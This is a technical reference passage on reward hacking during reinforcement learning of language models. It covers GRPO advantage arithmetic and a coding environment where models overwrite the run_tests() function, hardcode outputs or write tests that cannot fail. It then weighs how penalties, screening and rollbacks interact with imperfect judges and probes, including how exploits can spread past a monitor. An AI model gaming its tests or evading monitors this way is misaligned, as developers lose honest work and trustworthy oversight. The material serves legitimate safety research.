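# Penalizing, Discarding or Rolling Back: What to Do with Reward Hacks Detected during Reinforcement Learning

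## How reinforcement learning rewards an exploit, and how outcome checks catch it

In reinforcement learning, a stage of language model training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use it heavily for programming and mathematics, where a program can do the scoring. A *reward hack*, or exploit, is an attempt that scores well only because of a flaw in the grader, without doing the task as intended. For example, the model might overwrite the tests that should check its code, or hardcode the outputs that those tests expect. When a check catches such an attempt during training, the developer can lower its reward, leave it out of the update, or return the model to a copy of the weights saved before the exploit spread.

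### One training step

One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. In each step the training program draws a batch of prompts, the model writes several rollouts for every prompt, and the grader gives each rollout a number, its reward. The program then has to turn those numbers into a change of weights. A common way to do so is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline against which it judges each attempt. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

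$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. An advantage of zero adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage in it is zero, and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, this holds even when most of the answers are wrong. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) therefore throws such groups away and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtract the mean but skip the division, which alters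 the size of an advantage and leaves its sign alone.

Two further parts of the algorithm restrain the update, whether or not the reward was deserved. A clipping rule removes the incentive to shift the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) beyond a set limit in one update, and a penalty term pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself.

When the grader scores only the finished answer, Shao and colleagues assign the same advantage to all of its tokens, regardless of which lines of the program earned the score. If a rewarded rollout contains both a sensible attempt at the problem and a trick that disables the tests, training makes both more likely.

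### The test-overwriting environment

The most detailed measurements of how different responses to caught exploits affect training come from a small coding environment. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used it for most of the experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, and had presented an earlier version of it in a December 2025 blog post, *Steering RL Training*. The model is Qwen3-4B, which is open, has four billion parameters and answers without a written chain of reasoning. Its tasks are 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and before training it solves them in about 20% of attempts. Each training step uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 256 in all. A rollout earns 3.0 if its code passes every unit test and another 0.5 if the code is valid Python that compiles, so a correct solution earns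 3.5 and valid code that fails a test earns 0.5.

The loophole comes from one sentence in the prompt and the way the grader runs the code. A typical prompt asks for the median of two sorted arrays, gives examples and starter code, and adds that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". If the answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the original and the grader calls it. The prompt does not tell the model that it can do this. *Steering RL Training* argues that a researcher could easily make the same mistake by putting the tests in a setup block that runs before the model's code.

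Qwen3-4B exploited the opening in several ways. Some replacement functions contained only `return` or `pass`. Others printed the results without comparing them to anything, checked only the easy examples from the problem statement, or tested the code against wrong answers that matched its output.

Wong and colleagues sort every rollout by whether the code passes the real tests, whether it defines `run_tests()`, and, if so, whether it passes its own version. The rewards below are for code that compiles.

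| Category | Passes the real tests | Overwrites the test function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | 3.5 |
| Correct; attempted reward hack | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Reward hack | no | yes, and passes its own version | 3.5 |
| Attempted reward hack | no | yes, but fails its own version | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | no | no | 0.5 |

Only the third row counts as a reward hack. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests does not count, even though it uses the same trick and earns the same reward.

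The advantage formula shows why the exploit spreads fastest on problems that the model cannot solve. If one rollout in a group of sixteen overwrites the tests and the other fifteen fail honestly, the mean reward is about 0.69, the exploit's advantage is 3.87, and each failure gets −0.26. If eight of those failures were correct solutions instead, the exploit's advantage would drop to 0.88, the same as that of each correct solution. Wong and colleagues' experiments with problem difficulty are consistent with this. On the standard set, all of their unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where the model started at 49%, only 60% did, and the exploit took hold later. They attribute this to more frequent correct answers, which give the model a competing signal to learn from.

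*Steering RL Training* reports how often a model hacks when the loophole is left open and nothing is done to stop it. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Breakout, the point at which exploits outnumber correct solutions, came after roughly 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, the models hacked in about 79% of their answers on the evaluation set, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also overwrote the test function. The evaluation used other names for the function, such as `verify_answer`, so the models had learned more than how to output one fixed string. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked.

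These figures come from a handful of runs and depend on the wording of the prompt. In the single run whose prompt explained that `run_tests()` raises an error whenever a test fails, hacking still emerged, but at about 21%. Some of the 79% may therefore reflect the model's poor understanding of what the function was for. Models may also not learn to exploit other loopholes as quickly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some of them much harder to find. In those runs, the larger Qwen 3 models, at 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

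### Checking the outcome

An *outcome check* tests the finished rollout for signs that its reward was unearned. The most direct version is a second set of tests that the model's code cannot reach. EleutherAI pairs each exploitable grader with a secure one and compares their scores. A program that passes the first and fails the second has probably exploited something. But if the exploitable grader has too few tests, a program with a bug but no exploit can also pass it and fail the secure one. This explained many of the apparent hacks in an early version of EleutherAI's dataset. The hidden tests can also cover too little, so that a partial hack passes both graders.

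When a task lets the model edit a whole folder of files, the grader can keep a copy of the test files and compare it with the model's final version. This detects tampering directly, but it also flags legitimate changes when the task called for new tests, and it misses exploits that work through other files, such as a settings file that sets which tests to skip. The grader can instead restore the original test files before scoring, which removes the benefit of editing them even if nobody notices the edit. To find out which rollouts depended on the edit, the developer can score the work with both versions of the tests and look for programs that pass only with the model's version.

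Neither method helps against hardcoded outputs, since a program that returns the expected answers from a lookup table doesn't modify the test files. To catch this, a checker can change the numbers in each test, compute the right answers with a reference solution, and run the program again. A lookup table fails on inputs it does not contain. A legitimate program with a bug in some rare case may fail too, so a single failure is weak evidence of hardcoding, and going from passing every test to passing almost none is much stronger evidence. The method needs a trustworthy reference solution, and the submitted program must not be able to modify the new inputs. In one of EleutherAI's exploits, for example, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs that it passes to the submission, and the submission changes those inputs into cases whose answers it already has.

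All of these checks measure only results, so they miss some exploits. A program that overwrites the tests but would have passed them anyway also passes the hidden tests, and a botched overwrite counts as an ordinary failure. The *ground-truth monitor* in the test-overwriting environment flags neither. It applies the experimenters' definition without error, which is possible only because Wong and colleagues planted the loophole and knew what to look for.

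### Judges, probes and their error rates

A *monitor* is any detector that flags rollouts as exploits. Outcome checks are one kind, and two others work without running the code. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the prompt and the answer and scores how much the answer looks like a hack. The standard judge of Wong and colleagues is Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from the same family as the one being trained. Its instructions explain how the grading works and what reward hacking is in general, but don't mention the loophole. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the answer. The standard probe for the coding environment was trained on examples of deception and sycophancy unrelated to LeetCode.

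Judges and probes can therefore catch kinds of exploit that nobody has written a test for, and they work on tasks with no test to run, such as giving medical advice. They also fail differently from hidden tests, because a false comment in the code may mislead a judge but cannot change a test's result, and a probe reads internal states that training itself keeps changing.

A monitor's *recall* is the share of exploits that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of honest rollouts that it flags. Suppose a step of 256 rollouts contains 16 exploits and 240 honest attempts. A monitor that flags 12 of the exploits and 24 of the honest attempts has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10%. But 24 of its 36 flags, or two thirds, are wrong, because honest attempts are much more common than exploits.

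Wong and colleagues measured their coding monitors on held-out rollouts before using them in training. The last two columns apply the measured rates to the same imaginary step.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Exploits flagged, of 16 | Honest rollouts flagged, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 8 | 23 |
| Probe, looser threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 14 | 95 |
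| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 11 | 8 |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 14 | 11 |

Loosening the probe's threshold catches six more exploits but raises 72 more false alarms. The thresholds also transferred poorly to code. Wong and colleagues had set the probe's two thresholds to give false-positive rates of 5% and 10% on its own deception data, but on code the rates were about two and four times as high, respectively.

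### What a developer can do with a flagged rollout

The developer can let a caught exploit keep its reward, which has the same effect as having no monitor. In the running example, a penalty of 3.0 cancels the gain, so a caught exploit earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure. A larger penalty makes the exploit score lower than an honest failure. *Steering RL Training* considers a penalty of 4.0, which would leave the exploit at −0.5. *Screening* excludes the rollout from the group's mean and standard deviation and from the policy update. A *rollback* restores a checkpoint of the model from before the exploit spread and resumes training from there.

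Repairing the loophole comes first where it is possible. In the test-overwriting environment, the grader could define its own `run_tests()` after loading the answer, or keep the real tests in a separate process. An overwrite would then earn the same reward as a failure, so a complete repair has the same effect as detecting every overwrite and cancelling its reward. Wong and colleagues, after hundreds of training runs with monitors, still describe monitoring as no substitute for careful environment design.

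Repairing the grader, however, closes only the loopholes that someone has found, and a developer may first learn of one from exploits that appear during a run. By then, earlier updates have already made the exploit more likely, and fixing the grader does not reverse them. The fix may also take days, while the run continues on other tasks with their own flaws. Some graders cannot be repaired exactly. In Wong and colleagues' medical environment, the grader gives half credit to a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's mistaken guess, as a stand-in for language-model graders that favour agreeable answers. A developer who depends on such a language-model grader may have no exact rule to replace it with, and must then decide what reward to give rollouts that a fallible monitor flags.

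## One batch of rollouts under each response

Suppose the model writes sixteen rollouts for one prompt in the test-overwriting environment. Four solve the problem, four are honest failures, and eight are exploits. The monitor catches six of the exploits, misses two, and raises no false alarms. These counts are hypothetical, but the rewards come from Wong and colleagues, who give 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for an honest failure.

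The developer can leave the reward for each of the six caught exploits at 3.5, lower it to 0.5 with a penalty of 3.0, or lower it to −2.5 with a penalty of 6.0. Wong and colleagues tried both penalties, which are one and two times the reward for correctness. The developer can also discard the six and compute the mean from the other ten rollouts. The table has no row for a rollback because it doesn't change the advantages within a group.

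| Response to the six caught exploits | Group mean | Correct solutions and missed exploits | Caught exploits | Honest failures | Correct solutions and missed exploits, after division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward | 2.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 | +0.58 |
| Cancel the reward (penalty 3.0) | 1.625 | +1.875 | −1.125 | −1.125 | +1.29 |
| Penalty 6.0 | 0.5 | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | +1.15 |
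| Drop | 2.3 | +1.2 | none | −1.8 | +0.82 |

Every advantage column except the last shows the reward minus the group mean. In the second row, for example, six rollouts earn 3.5 and ten earn 0.5, so the mean is 1.625 and a passing rollout's advantage is 1.875. The last column divides this difference by the standard deviation, calculated with the group size in the denominator. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends partly on this convention. Using one less than the group size would give 0.56, 1.25, 1.12 and 0.77.

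Correct solutions and missed exploits share a column because both receive a reward of 3.5 and neither is flagged, so they get the same advantage under every response. Anything that raises the advantage of correct solutions raises that of missed exploits equally, which is why every response in the table can select for exploits that the check misses.

Caught and missed exploits may also be so similar that making one more likely makes the others more likely too. The sum of all eight advantages then roughly measures the total push towards test-overwriting. It is +6.0 if the exploits keep their reward, −3.0 if the penalty cancels it, −12.0 if the penalty is 6.0, and +2.4 if the developer drops the caught exploits. Dropping them removes most of the push, but the two missed exploits still reinforce test-overwriting, with no penalized exploits to offset them.

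The effect on honest failures also differs from row to row. When the caught exploits keep their reward, an honest failure scores far below the mean, so training strongly discourages it. With a penalty of 6.0, it scores exactly the mean, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the effect of a larger penalty on passing rollouts. Doubling the penalty from 3.0 to 6.0 raises their advantage from 1.875 to 3.0 before division but lowers it from 1.29 to 1.15 afterwards, because the larger penalty also widens the spread of rewards. With a penalty of 30, passing rollouts would get +0.86, honest failures +0.64 and caught exploits −1.29. The update would then mostly separate flagged rollouts from unflagged ones and do little to teach the model to solve the problem. A penalty can also be too small, and the minimum needed to remove the incentive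 to exploit depends on how many exploits the monitor catches.

### What a penalty optimizes

The table covers one group. To see where many such updates lead, we can work out the average update and find which quantity it increases. The derivations here and under the next heading are this reference's own. They consider a single prompt and ignore the division by the standard deviation, the clipping rule and the KL term.

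Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes rollout y, r(y) the reward that the grader gives it, and m(y) the monitor's verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Write E for an average over the model's rollouts, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases a quantity fastest. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla E[r] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = E\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\big]$$

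The training program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling rollouts, multiplying each rollout's reward by ∇log π(y), the direction that makes that rollout more likely, and averaging the results. Subtracting a fixed baseline b from every reward doesn't change the estimate on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the mean of ∇log π(y) is zero.

GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline. That mean includes the rollout's own reward, which multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of size G (15/16 here) without changing its direction. In large groups this shrinkage becomes negligible. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm with access to the true average reward at every step.

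A penalty of size c replaces r(y) with r(y) − c·m(y). If p is the probability that a rollout goes unflagged, the training program is now increasing

$$E[r - c\,m] = E[r] - c\,(1-p)$$

which is the expected reward minus the penalty times the probability of a flagged rollout. Its gradient is ∇E[r] + c∇p, and the second term pushes the flagged share down. The worked group agrees with this. Its average reward before any penalty is 2.75 and its flagged share is 6/16, so a penalty of 3.0 should give 2.75 − 3.0 × 0.375 = 1.625, the mean in the table.

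The model can lower its flagged share by hacking less or by hacking in ways that the monitor misses, and the formula counts both as the same improvement.

The derivation assumes that the monitor always gives the same text the same verdict. A probe may not, because updating the model's weights can change the probe's score for the same text. The training program in *Steering RL Training* does not differentiate through the probe, so its update accounts only for changes in what the model writes, though the probe's verdicts can still drift as a side effect.

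### What dropping flagged rollouts optimizes

For screening, let V be the average reward of the unflagged rollouts. The average update multiplies r(y) − V by ∇log π(y) for every unflagged rollout and contains nothing for the flagged ones. Now split the probability of an unflagged rollout into two factors:

$$\pi(y) = p \cdot \pi_0(y)$$

Here p is the chance that the model writes something unflagged at all, and π₀(y) is the chance that, if it does, it writes y in particular. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ∇log π(y) = ∇log p + ∇log π₀(y). With E₀ for an average over unflagged rollouts only, the update becomes

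$$E\big[(1-m)(r-V)\nabla\log\pi\big] = p\,E_0[r-V]\,\nabla\log p \;+\; p\,E_0\big[(r-V)\nabla\log\pi_0\big]$$

The first term on the right is zero, because V is by definition the average of r over the unflagged rollouts. The second is the earlier identity applied to π₀, so it equals p∇V. On average, then, screening follows

$$p\,\nabla V = p\,\nabla E[\,r \mid \text{no flag}\,]$$

This update contains no term that lowers the share of flagged rollouts. In the worked group, the six surviving rollouts that passed together contribute +7.2 and the four that failed contribute −7.2, for a total of zero. The update therefore favours some unflagged rollouts over others without favouring unflagged rollouts as a class.

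The same split makes the four responses directly comparable. If every caught exploit ends up with the same reward w, the expected reward is pV + (1 − p)w, and its gradient is

$$p\,\nabla V + (V - w)\,\nabla p$$

In the worked group, V is 2.3. Keeping the reward means w = 3.5, so the coefficient of ∇p is −1.2 and training increases the flagged share. Cancelling the reward gives +1.8 and a penalty of 6.0 gives +4.8, so both decrease it. Screening drops the six caught exploits. Before division by the standard deviation, this has the same effect as giving each one a reward of 2.3 (w = V), which is the average for the rollouts the monitor let through and more than an honest failure earns.

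V can therefore be perfect even when most rollouts are exploits. A model that solves the problem in one rollout out of ten and writes a detectable exploit in the other nine has V = 3.5, the same as a model that always solves it. The flagged share may fall during screening, for example because the weights that help the model write correct solutions also make it exploit less, but it may equally rise. Hacking can thus spread even after the developer has dropped every flagged rollout.

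The factor p shrinks the update from a heavily flagged prompt relative to other prompts. It has less effect on the overall pace of training because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's change by a running estimate of its gradient's size. A constant factor across the whole batch therefore largely cancels.

### Four ways to discard

Two programs that both "zero out flagged samples" can change the share of flagged rollouts in opposite directions, depending on what they do with the rewards of those rollouts. The simplest change sets the advantages of flagged rollouts to zero but leaves their rewards in the group mean. In the worked group, the mean stays at 2.75, so unflagged rollouts get +0.75 if they pass and −2.25 if they fail, and the ten advantages sum to −4.5. For a general baseline b, the update is p∇V + (V − b)∇p, where p is the probability that a rollout is unflagged and V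 is the mean reward of unflagged rollouts. Here V − b is −0.45, so the program makes unflagged rollouts less likely and flagged ones more likely, even though it no longer rewards the caught exploits directly. If it first cancels the flagged rollouts' reward and then masks them, b falls to 1.625 and the coefficient of ∇p becomes +0.675, which decreases the flagged share.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran into this problem with a related method. They add two sets of neurons to the model, let flagged rollouts update only one of them, and remove that set after training. The remaining set is therefore trained as if the flagged rollouts had been dropped. Flagged rollouts tend to have high rewards, so when the mean included them, the remaining set learned from advantages that were negative on average. The researchers found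 this undesirable for stable performance, so they compute the mean from unflagged rewards only but keep all rewards in the standard deviation. In the worked group, this would give passing survivors an advantage of 1.2 / 1.30 = 0.92 instead of 0.82.

The last row of the table shows screening as Wong and colleagues apply it, which also leaves flagged rollouts out of the mean. This version stops training from pushing the model towards flagged rollouts, but it compares fewer attempts. Removing good attempts by mistake can also distort the comparison. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags every correct solution on some prompt, leaving only failures that compile, which score 0.5, and failures that do not, which score 0. The compiling failures are now above the mean, so training encourages them. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the same hazard for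 the sampling rule in *DAPO*, where a slightly better wrong answer gets a positive advantage once the correct responses are gone. This concern applies more to screening than to *DAPO*, which removes whole groups and never just the correct responses within one.

A developer can also refill the group by sampling the same prompt until it has sixteen unflagged rollouts. The average update then points along ∇V without the factor p, so heavily flagged prompts keep their weight. Refilling takes about 26 samples if ten in sixteen rollouts are unflagged, and 160 if only one in ten is. Two in every ten new rollouts that pass the monitor are still missed exploits, so refilling does not improve the ratio of exploits to solutions.

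Training systems without a monitor already sample some prompts more than others for other reasons. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder prompts more rollouts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once it has a correct response. If every attempt fails, it replaces one with a correct response saved from earlier. If the grader has a loophole, the monitor would also need to check responses before they end sampling or are saved for reuse. Otherwise, sampling could stop at an exploit, or the program could save an undetected exploit and train on it again later.

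The most drastic option drops the whole prompt whenever any of its rollouts is flagged. In the worked group, it is the only variant that discards the two missed exploits, but it also discards the four correct solutions. It works best when a group contains several exploits. With 75% recall and independent errors, a lone exploit goes undetected with probability 25%, while two exploits in the same group both go undetected with probability of about 6%. Early in a run, when exploits are rare, most will be alone in their group.

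With this option, false alarms can cause many groups of honest attempts to be discarded. Wong and colleagues' standard judge has a false-positive rate of 3.5%. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one attempt in 43% of groups of sixteen honest attempts. Their standard probe, with a false-positive rate of 9.6%, would do so in 80% of groups. In practice, errors probably cluster on certain prompts, which would reduce the number of lost groups but repeatedly remove the same prompts.

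*DAPO* also provides a precedent for dropping single rollouts, though for a reason unrelated to hacking. Its default was to penalize responses that exceeded the length limit, even though some contained sound reasoning. Masking the loss of these truncated responses raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. A later version added a penalty that grew with length, and the score rose from 38 to 41. Both changes helped, but the program measures length exactly, whereas an exploit monitor makes mistakes.

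### Groups without reward spread

A group in which all rewards are equal gives no learning signal, and the responses differ in when they create such groups. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, and its sixteen rollouts are twelve caught exploits and four honest failures. Cancelling the reward puts all sixteen at 0.5, so every advantage is zero. Dropping the exploits leaves four failures at 0.5, whose advantages are also zero. Neither response promotes or discourages the exploit on this prompt. With a penalty of 6.0, the mean reward is −1.75, so each caught exploit gets an advantage of −0.75 and each failure gets +2.25, which trains the model to fail honestly rather than exploit. *Steering RL Training* notes that nearly all rollouts in its own runs earn the 0.5 for format, so a reward of 0.5 usually results in an advantage of zero.

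If the four failures are replaced with correct solutions, cancelling the reward gives the solutions an advantage of +2.25 and the exploits −0.75, so training reinforces the solutions and discourages the exploits. Screening leaves only the four solutions, all with a reward of 3.5, so the model learns nothing from the group. With one correct solution and fifteen caught exploits, cancelling the reward gives the solution a normalized advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of sixteen. Under screening, the solution is the only rollout left, so its reward equals the mean and its advantage is zero, an effect that Ward and colleagues note for their own baseline. Screening can therefore discard the training signal from correct solutions on prompts where the model mostly exploits.

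Wong and colleagues warn that groups with no spread in reward can become much more common when the monitor drops many rollouts, which shrinks the effective batch. The usual remedy is the rule in *DAPO*, which replaces these groups with new prompts. If the developer combines this rule with screening, the program has to check for spread after it removes the flagged rollouts. Before screening, the twelve exploits and four failures have different rewards, so the rule would keep the group.

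*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the replacement rule for mathematics but points out that discarded prompts still use up rollouts. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because the longest responses take up most of the generation time in a synchronized system anyway. Its run reached the same performance sooner with the rule than without it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* found less benefit. With groups of eight, the rule hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked at around step 75.

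Replacement also changes what the model learns from hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, when the model solves a prompt less than half the time, replacement amplifies the average advantage of incorrect responses more than that of correct ones. A correct response to a hard prompt nearly always shares its group with failures, so the group would have been kept anyway. Most incorrect responses come from groups where every response failed. Their advantages are zero, so removing them raises the average size of the advantages that remain. Training then gives more weight to avoiding sampled failures and less to repeating the rare success. In a hackable environment, this imbalance is not always harmful, because the rare success may be an exploit that the detector missed.

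### Why the KL term may still apply

The KL term penalizes the model's distance from its reference copy, which here is the model at the start of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that standard GRPO puts this distance directly into the loss. The KL term is therefore separate from the advantage, so a program can remove a rollout's reward signal while keeping its KL term.

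Wong and colleagues do this for screened rollouts so the total KL loss stays comparable with runs without screening. Another reason is that the program uses the rollouts it samples to estimate how far the model has moved from its starting point. If it used only unflagged ones, the estimate would miss even large changes in the kinds of text that the monitor flags.

Screening has nothing to lower the flagged share, with a small exception if the KL term is kept. That term pulls the model towards the starting model, which almost never overwrote the tests, and so away from the exploit. But Wong and colleagues weight the term at only 0.001, and it also pulls against useful changes.

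In other systems, dropped rollouts have no influence. Ward and colleagues mask the entire gradient of a flagged rollout, including the KL term, for the neurons that they keep. The KL term already had zero weight in their runs with Qwen3-8B. *DAPO* removes the KL term, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

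## Penalizing: how large the penalty must be and what false alarms cost

A penalty removes the incentive to exploit only if it outweighs the reward from exploits the monitor misses. How large it must be depends on the monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate, and on how often the model could have earned the reward honestly.

### The break-even rule

Let R be the reward for correctness, P the penalty, and s the solve rate, meaning the share of honest attempts at a given prompt that pass the tests. Let r now stand for the monitor's recall and q for its false-positive rate. Every rollout that compiles earns the same 0.5 for format, so that part cancels out. An exploit earns R and loses P whenever the monitor flags it, which averages R − rP. An honest attempt earns R with probability s and loses P with probability q, which averages sR − qP. The exploit pays better when

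$$R - rP > sR - qP, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s < 1 - \frac{(r-q)\,P}{R}$$

The group mean lies between these two averages. When the exploit's average is the higher one, its expected advantage is positive and training makes exploiting more likely on that prompt. (This again ignores the division by the standard deviation.)

The rule depends on the monitor only through r − q. A monitor that flags at random has r = q, so a penalty of any size leaves the incentive to hack unchanged.

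Wong and colleagues simulated less accurate monitors by randomly flipping the ground-truth monitor's verdicts. At 90% accuracy, r is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so with a penalty equal to R, exploits still earn more reward on average than honest attempts on prompts the model solves less than 20% of the time. At 70% accuracy, this threshold rises to 60%. At 50%, exploits earn more on every prompt the model doesn't always solve. The table gives the rule's results for these monitors and the trained ones, with R = 3.0.

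| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Exploit pays below this solve rate: penalty 1.5 | Penalty 3.0 | Penalty 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 60% | 20% | never pays |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 79% | 59% | 17% |
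| Probe, looser threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 76% | 52% | 3% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 68% | 36% | never pays |

On a prompt that the model never solves, s is zero, and an exploit has a lower expected reward than an honest attempt only if P exceeds R/(r − q). A penalty of exactly R, which cancels the reward of a caught exploit, is therefore enough on such prompts only if the monitor makes no mistakes. The penalty must exceed 3.75 with the 90% monitor, 4.7 with the judge, and about 7.2 with the probe at its standard threshold.

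### A run with too small a penalty

*Steering RL Training* describes a run that failed in this way with the simulated 90% monitor and a penalty of 3.0. Around step 50, the monitor missed a few exploits, which lifted the average reward of exploits above the overall average, so the update reinforced them. By about step 100, exploits made up roughly 20% of rollouts, or about 50 in each batch of 256. With that many, their average reward settled near its expected value of 0.8 (nine in ten earned 0.5 and one in ten earned 3.5), while honest failures earned 0.5. The monitor's accuracy stayed high throughout, so the exploit spread without the model learning to fool the monitor.

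A penalty of 4.0 would lower the exploits' average to −0.10. This comparison credits honest failures with the full 0.5, but a monitor with flipped verdicts also penalizes a tenth of them, which lowers their average to 0.2 under the smaller penalty and 0.1 under the larger one. Exploiting is still the worse choice under the larger penalty, but by 0.2 instead of 0.6.

Wong and colleagues consider the same accuracy and the same penalty and arrive at a more comfortable comparison: 0.8 for an exploit against about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. Their second number describes honest attempts in general, at the average solve rate of about 35% that they saw when hacking breaks out. The sum is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. (They describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, which would give about 1.45. The figure of 1.25 fits if false alarms hit a tenth of all honest attempts.)

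Both comparisons hold, because 35% is an average over prompts and GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 70% of the time and never solves the other half. On the solvable half, an honest attempt averages 2.3 and an exploit 0.8, so training favours honest attempts. On the other half, an honest attempt averages 0.2 and an exploit still gets 0.8. The model therefore learns to exploit on the prompts it cannot solve, even though honest attempts average 1.25 over the whole set, more than the exploit's 0.8. Whether exploiting then spreads to the solvable half depends on how well the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

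### Where the measured runs depart from the rule

Some runs hacked less than the rule predicts. In *Steering RL Training*, only one penalty run, the one with the 90% monitor, ended with hacking above 20%. The three runs with the 70% monitor all stayed below that level, although under the rule exploits should have earned more reward on average than honest attempts on every prompt with a solve rate under 60%.

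With only three runs, this may be due to luck. The rule also compares payoffs for a model that already exploits successfully, whereas Qwen3-4B almost never overwrites the tests at first, and an early overwrite may not work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, saw early overwrites fail in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which had write access to the test function. From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but they used real assertions that their own solutions then failed. After about ten steps they had mostly gone back to solving the problems. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail. Before they switched to print statements, an overwrite was worth much less than R, and a weak monitor might have been enough to keep overwrites rare.

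Trained monitors did worse than the rule implies. At a penalty of 3.0, the break-even solve rate is 36% for the judge and 60% for the simulated 70% monitor, so the judge should give better protection. But Wong and colleagues found that the simulated monitor matched or beat the judge at both suppressing hacks and preserving coding performance. The simulated monitor's errors stay random throughout training, whereas the judge's recall fell as the model's exploits changed.

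Two judges with nearly the same error rates before training can also lead to different results. GLM 5.1, a larger model than Qwen3 235B, has a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 4.2%, so its break-even solve rate is 37%. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. A developer who wants to set the penalty by the rule therefore has to keep measuring r and q during training, on rollouts whose true labels are known.

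### Why easier problems reduce hacking

Without a penalty, P is zero and an exploit earns more reward on average than an honest attempt for every prompt that the model sometimes fails. The average gain is (1 − s)R, so it is smaller on easier prompts, where the solve rate s is higher. It is 2.4 at the standard set's initial solve rate of 20% and about 1.5 at the easy set's 49%. This fits the finding by Wong and colleagues that hacking appeared 70 steps later on the easy set.

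A smaller gain alone would only delay the exploit, but 40% of the unmonitored runs on the easy set never hacked. These runs had not just stopped too soon, because the hacking rates barely changed when Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs to 800 steps. A likely reason is that the model keeps learning to solve the problems honestly. As its solve rate on a prompt approaches 100%, the exploit's advantage on that prompt approaches zero, so a model that learns to solve the prompt before it finds the exploit has little to gain from hacking.

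With a monitor in place, an easier problem can reverse the incentive. Under the 90% monitor and a penalty of 3.0, exploiting has the higher expected reward on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, but honest work does on one that it solves 30% of the time. Wong and colleagues saw less hacking on easier sets in monitored runs too.

Wu and Tang separated the effect of solve rate from other differences between easy and hard problems. They kept a set of easy and medium problems fixed and limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting the tests. Since the problems were the same, the shortage of honest reward must have caused the earlier hacking. Making the problems easier helped only Phi-4-mini, which kept solving them legitimately. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and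 still went back to hacking.

Wong and colleagues tried another way to reward honest work, giving each solution partial credit for the fraction of tests it passed. The first 50 exploits in a run then received smaller advantages. Hacking began slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and hacking ended up about as common as it was without partial credit.

### Varying the weight, the threshold and the form of the penalty

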